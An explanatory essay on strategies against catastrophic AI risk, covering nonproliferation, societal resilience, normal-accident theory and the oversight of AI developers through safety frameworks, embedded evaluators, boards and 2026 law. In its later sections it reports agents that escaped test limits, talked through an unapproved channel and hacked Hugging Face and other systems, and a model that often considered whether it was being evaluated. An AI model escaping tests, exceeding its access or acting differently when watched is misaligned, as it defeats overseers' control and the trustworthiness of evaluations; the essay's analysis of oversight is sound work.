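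A ban on releasing model weights is easy to verify because any release is public, but a release cannot be undone. A cap on training is harder to check. Satellites can find large data centres and inspectors can count the chips in them, but inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, and few governments would let a rival read their code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code on site and report only whether the project complies. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system. Inspectors who did detect a forbidden training run, however, might do so early enough to stop it.

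## The case for resilience: defences spread across individuals, organisations and society

Supporters of resilience expect chip licences, secret model weights and treaties to fail more often as a technology gets cheaper. They would rather make society harder to harm, with clean air and ready vaccines to protect people from new pathogens, and hospitals that can work from paper if a hacker takes down their computers. Many of these defences work whatever the source of the danger. Stockpiled respirators, for example, are equally useful whether a pandemic started with a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an infection from a bat.

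### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) provide a framework for this view. Most work on the risks of advanced AI tries to change what AI systems can do or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues want more effort to go into adaptation, which takes the capabilities and their users as given and reduces the harm that follows. Governments already take both approaches to climate change, cutting emissions and building flood defences for the warming that happens anyway. The paper cites an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

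In this framework, harm from AI passes through five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes some initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three stages. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist group uses AI to help it break into the computers that control a city's electricity, and the power goes off. The wider damage could include deaths in hospitals, lost business and, if the government blames a foreign state, even a war.

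- Avoidance reduces the number of attempts. Governments can agree to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists together, and operators can look for intruders inside their networks and throw them out before they strike.
- Defence makes attempts less likely to succeed. Operators can use AI to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. They can also share what they learn, because a stealthy campaign may become visible only when several companies compare notes.
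- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. Hospitals can keep backup generators, cities can rehearse restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the losses.

If attackers make n attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success costs L, the expected yearly loss is n × p × L. Avoidance lowers n, defence lowers p and remedy lowers L. With 100 attempts, a one in ten chance of success and a cost of $1 billion per success, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Halving all three numbers reduces it to $1.25 billion, the same result as cutting one of them by seven-eighths. But this reasoning suits only losses that people can recover from.

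Defences have to change as the technology does, so Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle. People identify and assess a risk, choose a response, and carry it out and measure whether it worked, which starts the cycle again. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. For the electricity grid, the cycle might begin when a developer's tests show that a new model can break into the software that runs substations. Officials would find out which utilities use that software and compare the cost of patching it with the cost of more spares or more rehearsals. After the utilities made the changes, friendly hackers would attack them again using the newest model.

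The cycle can be very slow. Countries took decades to act on the evidence about smoking, and Bernardi and colleagues expect similar delays where people disagree about the risk, institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Bernardi's shorter account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives a more encouraging example, although progress there was also slow. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970, some sixty years after people began driving mass-produced cars. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving then brought deaths down, even as the number of vehicles kept growing.

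### The falling cost of a dangerous capability

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) replies to Hendrycks and colleagues. She shares their fear that terrorists could use AI to kill millions, but she thinks a serious attempt to keep capable models from terrorists would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Her reason is that the cost of matching a particular model falls quickly, even though each new best model costs more to train than its predecessors did. The computing power to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Bernardi and colleagues note that two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

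Toner asks what would have happened to nuclear inspection if bombs had needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could have started by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anybody with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology didn't develop like that, but she thinks AI does. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

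This argument applies to fixed levels of capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Toner is more hopeful about controls at the frontier, where developers may need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Export controls can limit how many companies or countries build clusters of that size, though they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

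A new capability appears first in the most advanced models and takes time to spread, which also gives everyone else some warning. Toner calls the time to act on that warning an adaptation buffer. Operators of power and water systems could learn what kinds of attack to expect, and software companies could build the best models' skills into ordinary security products before attackers gain those skills. Against pathogens, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she isn't an expert in either field and that her lists are only a sketch.

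She also supports some delay. If developers wait a year or two before releasing a capability openly, the buffer gets longer, and tests that reveal the capability early let defenders start sooner. In 2025 she judged that the buffer for one danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known biological threats. Her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests, because both sides would slow the spread of dangerous models, though she would do so only to buy time for defence.

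Toner also explains how the plan could fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's laptops much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against an AI that escaped human control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

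### A single chokepoint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raise a political objection to central control. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they discuss when a technology justifies "extraordinary" government intervention, and list three features of such intervention. The government acts on a harm it predicts rather than one that has happened. It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose customers might misuse its product. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by declaring an emergency. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

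A ban on releasing the weights of expert virologist models would rest on a prediction and would burden developers who mean no harm, but a legislature could still pass it as an ordinary law. Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject all precaution. They call American export controls on chips a modest step and think testing models before release could give defenders more time.

Their practical worry is that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, and they think AI has none as dependable as enriched uranium. The main techniques are public and, by their estimate, models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. To keep dangerous capabilities out of public reach permanently, a government would have to license releases and restrict what researchers publish. If someone still found a much cheaper way to train models, the whole defence could fail at once, and a country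 that had neglected its other defences would suffer most.

A single breakthrough is less likely to defeat many defences at once if they are different in kind. An AI model that finds a flaw in one hospital's software may well find it in every hospital that uses the same product, but it cannot hack paper forms.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the history of cybersecurity encouraging. For years, anyone has been able to download tools called fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs and find flaws far faster than a person could. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems and could fix what they found. In the internet's early years, though, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause similar trouble, particularly for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which have few security experts.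 They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of those systems.

For biological weapons, a resilience approach would concentrate on what an attacker must do after getting information from a model. The attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether the customer learned about it from an AI or from a textbook.

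### Inventions that favour the defender

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would go further and change which technologies people build. His programme in *d/acc* (2025), "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", would speed up inventions that shift the offence-defence balance towards defenders, as long as they don't give a central authority more power. Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first, but he would accept a strong central authority, which Buterin fears may itself be dangerous.

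He sorts defensive technology into four kinds. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries that keep a town running when the grid fails. Biological defence includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that many factories can make from published instructions. Cyber defence includes programs mathematically proven to do what their designers intended, and "sandboxes" that stop a malicious program from reaching the rest of a computer. Information defence helps people spot falsehoods. Community Notes, for example, adds a correction to a post on the social network X when people who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful.

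Buterin illustrates biological defence with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, so most people carry on as usual. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they have it, and the outbreak is over in two months.

Two moderately effective measures can together stop an outbreak that neither would stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Clean air halves that to 1.5, but the outbreak still grows. If 60 per cent of people also take precautions that prevent two-thirds of the infections they would pass on, the number falls by a further 40 per cent, to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks, without anyone having to force the other 40 per cent to join in. The precautions alone would have left the number at 1.8.

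Some critics expect superintelligence very soon and argue that, although half a century would be long enough to build these defences, a few years might not be. Buterin found this criticism the most compelling. In reply, he supports legal liability and, if that is too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new approval every week, and each approval would have to cover every chip or none. This is a form of central control, though Buterin has tried to make it hard for one government to abuse. He regards it as a stopgap, because he thinks whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

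He has also argued that even a hostile superintelligence would find it hard to kill a well-defended humanity. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies that a superintelligence would probably think of a better method than any that people can imagine. If so, even a long list of defences against known threats would not offer much reassurance.

### Households, organisations and countries

Sweden already asks ordinary households to take part in national defence. *Basics of home preparedness*, from the country's civil defence agency, MCF, advises people to be ready to look after themselves for at least a week, which gives the authorities time to organise. In 2024 the government sent a brochure, *In case of crisis or war*, to more than five million households, the Swedish Chamber of Commerce reported. MCF argues that people who can manage alone leave more help for those who cannot. Suppose a town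 of 10,000 households loses its power and water, and relief workers can supply 2,000 of them. If 8,000 households have prepared, the workers can supply all the rest, but if only 3,000 have, 5,000 households go without.

Swedes have taken significantly more preparedness measures than other Europeans, according to PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk awareness and preparedness of the EU population*. That comparison cannot separate the effect of preparedness campaigns from those of wealth, long winters or proximity to Russia. Örebro University's *Household preparedness campaigns during times of uncertainty engage* reports that engagement varies with social background, political involvement and trust in other people and the authorities. If the households that ignore the advice are also the ones that would cope worst, the average overstates the country's preparedness.

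For an organisation, resilience often means being able to work without the technology that normally makes work easier. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of business. He wants utilities to keep a manual way of running their systems, despite the cost. Firms could limit how fast an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) can work, so that a malfunctioning one cannot order thousands of parts before anyone notices. A person who lets an agent manage their money could keep some in an account the agent cannot access.

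Jackson doesn't measure how well any of this works, but utilities have had to rely on manual fallbacks before. In December 2015, hackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours.

Hospitals and banks have defences of their own. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts that run England's hospitals and other health services, and forced the NHS to cancel thousands of appointments. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. Many American banks belong to Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme for storing a protected copy of customers' account data every night, so that customers can still get at their money if an attack destroys the bank's records. Preparation is patchy, though.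 In Combitech's *Businesses’ preparedness is strengthening, but uneven progress poses risks* (2026), a survey of 1,006 Swedish business decision-makers, 57 per cent said their businesses had cybersecurity measures in place and only 31 per cent said they had prepared for war.

Some defences are too large for any household or firm. Sweden has acquired an antibiotics factory, begun buying a grain reserve and built up stocks for treating serious injuries, according to the Swedish defence ministry's *Sverige bygger motståndskraft* (2026). Countries can also look for outbreaks before patients reach a doctor. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no doctor had reported a case. The health service offered a booster vaccine to children aged one to nine across the city, and nobody is known to have been paralysed. Nobody can tell how many would have been paralysed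 without the boosters, a common difficulty in judging preparations that seem to have worked.

### Fire safety as a worked example

Fire offers better evidence, because it is common, and rich countries have spent centuries defending against it. After San Francisco burned in 1906, stricter building codes and better firefighting seemed to have ended fires that consumed whole city districts, until a firestorm struck Oakland in 1991, as Kieran Mulvaney recounts for History.com.

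Deaths in ordinary fires have fallen too. Between 1975 and 2000, the share of American homes with a smoke alarm rose from 10 per cent to at least 92 per cent, and fire deaths fell by about half, according to *Protection From Fire Risks* (2026) by NIST, the US government's standards laboratory. Bed fires once caused one in six fire deaths, and deaths from them have fallen by two-thirds since new laws required safer mattresses. NIST also credits its research and the laws that followed with a 30 per cent fall in deaths from fires started by cigarettes. In the terms of Bernardi and colleagues, a cigarette that is less likely to set furniture alight is avoidance, a mattress that resists the flame is defence, and a fire engine is remedy. It is hard to say how much each contributed, especially because fewer Americans smoked.

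Messerschmidt's *Fire Safety in the US since 1980* compares death rates in reported home fires from 2014 to 2018. Homes with neither an alarm nor automatic extinguishing equipment such as sprinklers had 12 deaths per 1,000 fires, homes with only an alarm had 5.9, and homes with sprinklers and a wired-in alarm had 1.1. Homes with sprinklers tend to be newer, so other features of the building probably explain some of the difference.

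Combining several defences can make apartment buildings much safer from fire. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) reports that in 2023 fires killed 1.2 of every million people in American apartments built or substantially remodelled since 2000, compared with 7.7 per million in older apartments. The model code for new apartment buildings requires sprinklers, self-closing doors and fire-resistant walls between homes. Pew found no sign that residents' age or income explained the difference, but it didn't try to estimate how much each feature contributed.

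This protection is expensive. *Total Cost of Fire in the United States* (Zhuang, Payyappalli and colleagues, 2017) estimates that fires in buildings cost the country $328.5 billion in 2014, or 1.9 per cent of GDP and about $1,000 per person. Losses, including a money value for deaths and injuries, accounted for only $55.4 billion. The remaining $273.1 billion was the cost of protection and insurance, including $57.4 billion for fire safety in construction, $41.9 billion for local fire departments, and $46.9 billion for volunteer firefighters' time, valued at the cost of replacing them with paid ones.

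Whether the money was well spent depends on what would have happened without it. Between 1980 and 2014, yearly spending on protection rose by $159.6 billion after inflation, while yearly losses fell by only $49.6 billion. But the country also grew. If losses had risen in line with the population, they would have reached about $147 billion by 2014, which is $92 billion more than actual losses but still less than the extra spending. If they had risen in line with the economy, they would have reached about $260 billion, and the saving of more than $200 billion would exceed the extra spending. Neither calculation includes the benefit of preventing city-wide fires, which earlier generations had already learned to do.

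Individual measures can also cost more than they are worth. Pew Charitable Trusts cites a Massachusetts study which found that putting sprinklers in new one- and two-family homes cost an average of $7,000 more per home than the benefits were worth. Requiring sprinklers might even increase fire deaths if it led to fewer new houses, because more people would stay in old ones, where fires are deadlier.

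The United States had 1.39 million fires in 2024, which killed 3,920 people, according to NFPA's *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026). Engineers can learn a great deal from so many fires, but they won't have nearly as many engineered pandemics to study. Terrorists, unlike fires, would also look for ways around defences. Experience with fires is therefore a better guide to frequent accidents, such as failures in computer networks, than to rare and deliberate attacks.

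### Everyone's job and nobody's

Resilience needs work from almost everybody, so critics can fairly ask who will do it. Jackson describes a weakest-link problem that researchers noticed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A firm may not protect itself if it expects harm to reach it through less careful neighbours.

Suppose each of ten connected firms has a 10 per cent chance a year of causing an accident that would cost it $100 million, and can remove that chance by spending $8 million a year. Each unprotected firm also has a 5 per cent chance a year of passing an equally costly failure to any given neighbour, though a second failure in the same year adds no further cost. If its neighbours are all protected, a firm will buy protection, because spending $8 million avoids an expected loss of $10 million. If none of its nine neighbours is protected, there is a 37 per cent chance that at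 least one of them will pass it a failure. Protection then helps only in the other 63 per cent of years, so it is worth only $6.3 million and the firm will not buy it. With no firm protected, each can expect to lose about $43 million a year, compared with the $8 million each would spend if all were protected.

A rule that made every firm protect itself would leave all of them better off. Fire safety relies on such rules. Builders must follow a code, mattress makers must meet a standard, and towns pay for fire engines. Sweden has tried to divide civil defence work in a similar way. MTFA, the agency that analyses the country's total defence, likens the system to a staircase, in which every state agency under the government has some responsibility, designated preparedness agencies have more, and those that lead a whole sector or region have the most.

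Somebody also has to pay for defences, such as open-source vaccines, that benefit people who contribute nothing. Buterin wants better ways to fund these without a central planner choosing among them. In his latest scheme, jurors compare pairs of projects and judge which contributed more to a given result, and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects. He developed it partly because critics complained that an earlier method had become a popularity contest.

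Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires, such as funding many programmes and getting agencies to cooperate. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies much more easily. They argue that the country has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI won't be the last technology to need it. The record is discouraging. The national stockpile gave out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when covid arrived in 2020.

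Toner sees an advantage in spreading the work so widely, because towns, start-ups and state governments can begin without a worldwide agreement. Some of their measures will be useless unless their neighbours adopt them too, but a hospital that buys a generator will have power in a blackout even if no other hospital buys one.

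## The case for overseeing the organisations that build the technology

Supporters of overseeing organisations would start with the companies that train the most capable AI models and the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens, because there are so few of them. Only a handful of such companies and a few dozen such laboratories exist in the world, while a single country has thousands of hospitals and power stations to protect. Their staff are also usually the first to know about a new danger, and an accident there can happen before anyone outside has heard of the technology that caused it.

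Whether such oversight can work depends partly on who is right in an older dispute among sociologists. Some think good management can keep a very dangerous technology safe, while others think certain technologies will eventually fail however well people run them.

### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, set out the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed, and a tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators wrongly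 took this to mean that it had closed. Readings from other instruments led them to believe, wrongly, that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

Perrow blamed two features of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow each other quickly with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a department can lose its timetable without causing a wider failure. A nuclear plant has both features, and Perrow argued that any system with both will sooner or later have a serious accident. He called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they come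 from the nature of the system.

Perrow doubted that better management could prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but must follow a drill at once when it is tightly coupled. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but keep and improve technologies such as air travel, whose accidents kill far fewer people.

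Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, later objected that even Three Mile Island didn't fit the theory. Eighteen months before that accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake with the cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, an inspector who read the company's files might have prevented the accident.

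### How some organisations avoid accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which had far fewer accidents than expected. On aircraft carriers, crews barely out of their teens launch and land jets, sometimes less than a minute apart, on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Air traffic controllers keep thousands of planes apart every day.

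Their leaders put safety ahead of output, and their staff train constantly and check each other's work. These organisations also reward people for reporting mistakes. On one carrier, a sailor admitted to losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted every plane in the air to bases on shore until somebody found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

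The group also answered Perrow's point about opposite demands by arguing that a good organisation can switch between ways of working. On an aircraft carrier, orders pass down the ranks on a quiet day. When the deck is busy, the person who knows most about a problem tends to decide, and the most junior sailor can stop a landing. In air traffic control, colleagues gather round an overloaded controller to help watch for planes on a collision course.

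### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal. The arsenal had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war, which seemed to support the Berkeley group's theory. If that theory was right, the archives should contain evidence of backups that worked and commanders who learned from errors, whereas Perrow's theory implied that there should be records of close calls, some of them caused by the safety measures.

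Sagan found many close calls. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. The pilots believed a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights and stopped them.

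In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup. If the Air Force lost contact with the radar, the crew could check whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. If the plane had hit the radar and a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

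Sagan also found that the military often learned little from such events, because officers had reasons to hide them or blame someone junior. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. La Porte replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up" that his group had never claimed good management could prevent every accident. The Volk Field incident supports both sides, because a safety system nearly launched the fighters and an alert officer stopped them.

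The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not prove that the organisations controlling the weapons are safe. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without one. At 5 per cent a year, it would still have had an 8 per cent chance. An organisation with a clean record may be safe or lucky, and its managers have a strong incentive to believe it is safe. That is a good reason to let outsiders examine its near misses.

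### What this implies for AI developers

In July 2026, several AI agents at OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee. This looks like interactive complexity, because the agents affected each other through a channel their developers hadn't planned. Agents also work quickly, which tightens the coupling. A developer can loosen the coupling by slowing the agents down or requiring a person to approve risky steps, though either change makes them less useful.

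An AI company has some disadvantages that an aircraft carrier does not. A deck crew repeats the same operation thousands of times and finds out immediately whether each one went well. AI developers change their product every few months, and a flaw in a model's aims may stay hidden for much longer. Developers also compete with each other, which makes it harder for their leaders to put safety ahead of output.

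They can still copy the habit of reporting mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on long tasks failed in new ways when a small group of employees used it. The company's tests had missed these failures. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. The Berkeley group would want an organisation to behave this way, but outsiders know what happened only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

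### How a safety framework works

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a written plan for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. It specifies a capability threshold, the tests that show whether a model has reached it, the safeguards the company must then have, and who makes the decision.

Anthropic used its framework in this way in May 2025, before it released its model Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, volunteers tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though the results didn't prove that it had. It therefore added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened the security around the model's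 weights. The framework gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined one of Anthropic's risk assessments in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's staff agreed that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

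Companies can also test the wrong thing or test too late. In the past, outside testers usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier. A model that a company uses internally can do harm long before its release. The risk also depends on the people and software that monitor the model, and testing the model alone does not assess them.

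Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use if the model suspected it was being tested.

Under a voluntary framework, the company still writes the rules, can change them, interprets the results and makes money if the model passes. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. That may be true, but it means that voluntary frameworks become weaker as competition increases.

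### METR inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators had little independence until recently. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Anthropic could similarly have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing.

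Anthropic announced better terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. They can publish whatever they conclude. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them.

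METR staff had been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that over eleven weeks they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. A government that wants warning of AI improving itself could hardly get this information by testing a finished product.

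According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted from the published version a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing.

A committee of the British Parliament asked to see METR's full report on Anthropic. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that keeping secrets from competitors is no reason to keep them from Parliament. His argument seems fair, and a bank could not refuse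 its regulator in this way.

METR's check is also less useful if it depends on Anthropic's methods. If the company's assessors miss one danger in five and METR independently misses one in five, together they miss only one in 25. But if METR relies on the same data and tests, they may both miss the same one in five.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks).

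Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

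| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff interviews | Anthropic can redact set categories but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
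| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a serious conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet and that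 the company expects to deepen access over time.

The rules about conversations with employees could matter a great deal. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Inspectors most need to hear from people like the engineer who warned about Davis-Besse, but a worried employee may not want the company to know about the conversation.

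Transluce has a different safeguard. A committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so people with authority over the company will see the evidence even if the public doesn't.

### Who can stop a company from within

An evaluator can warn a company, but only the board and whoever elects it can order the company to stop. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it gave a single share 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all other matters. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own.

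The trust can replace directors who ignore a danger, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model. The trustees cannot do either themselves, and they would have to learn about the danger in time. The founders can outvote all other shareholders, for instance if investors demanded faster releases, but they cannot use those votes to choose the majority of the board. Public shareholders can neither outvote the founders nor choose the majority of the board. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

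The formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to control a company. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they ever opposed a popular chief executive.

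### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

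Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Agents at both companies had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law would apply to a model on sale but not to much of what can go wrong before it is sold.

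California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for repeated violations. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

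The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

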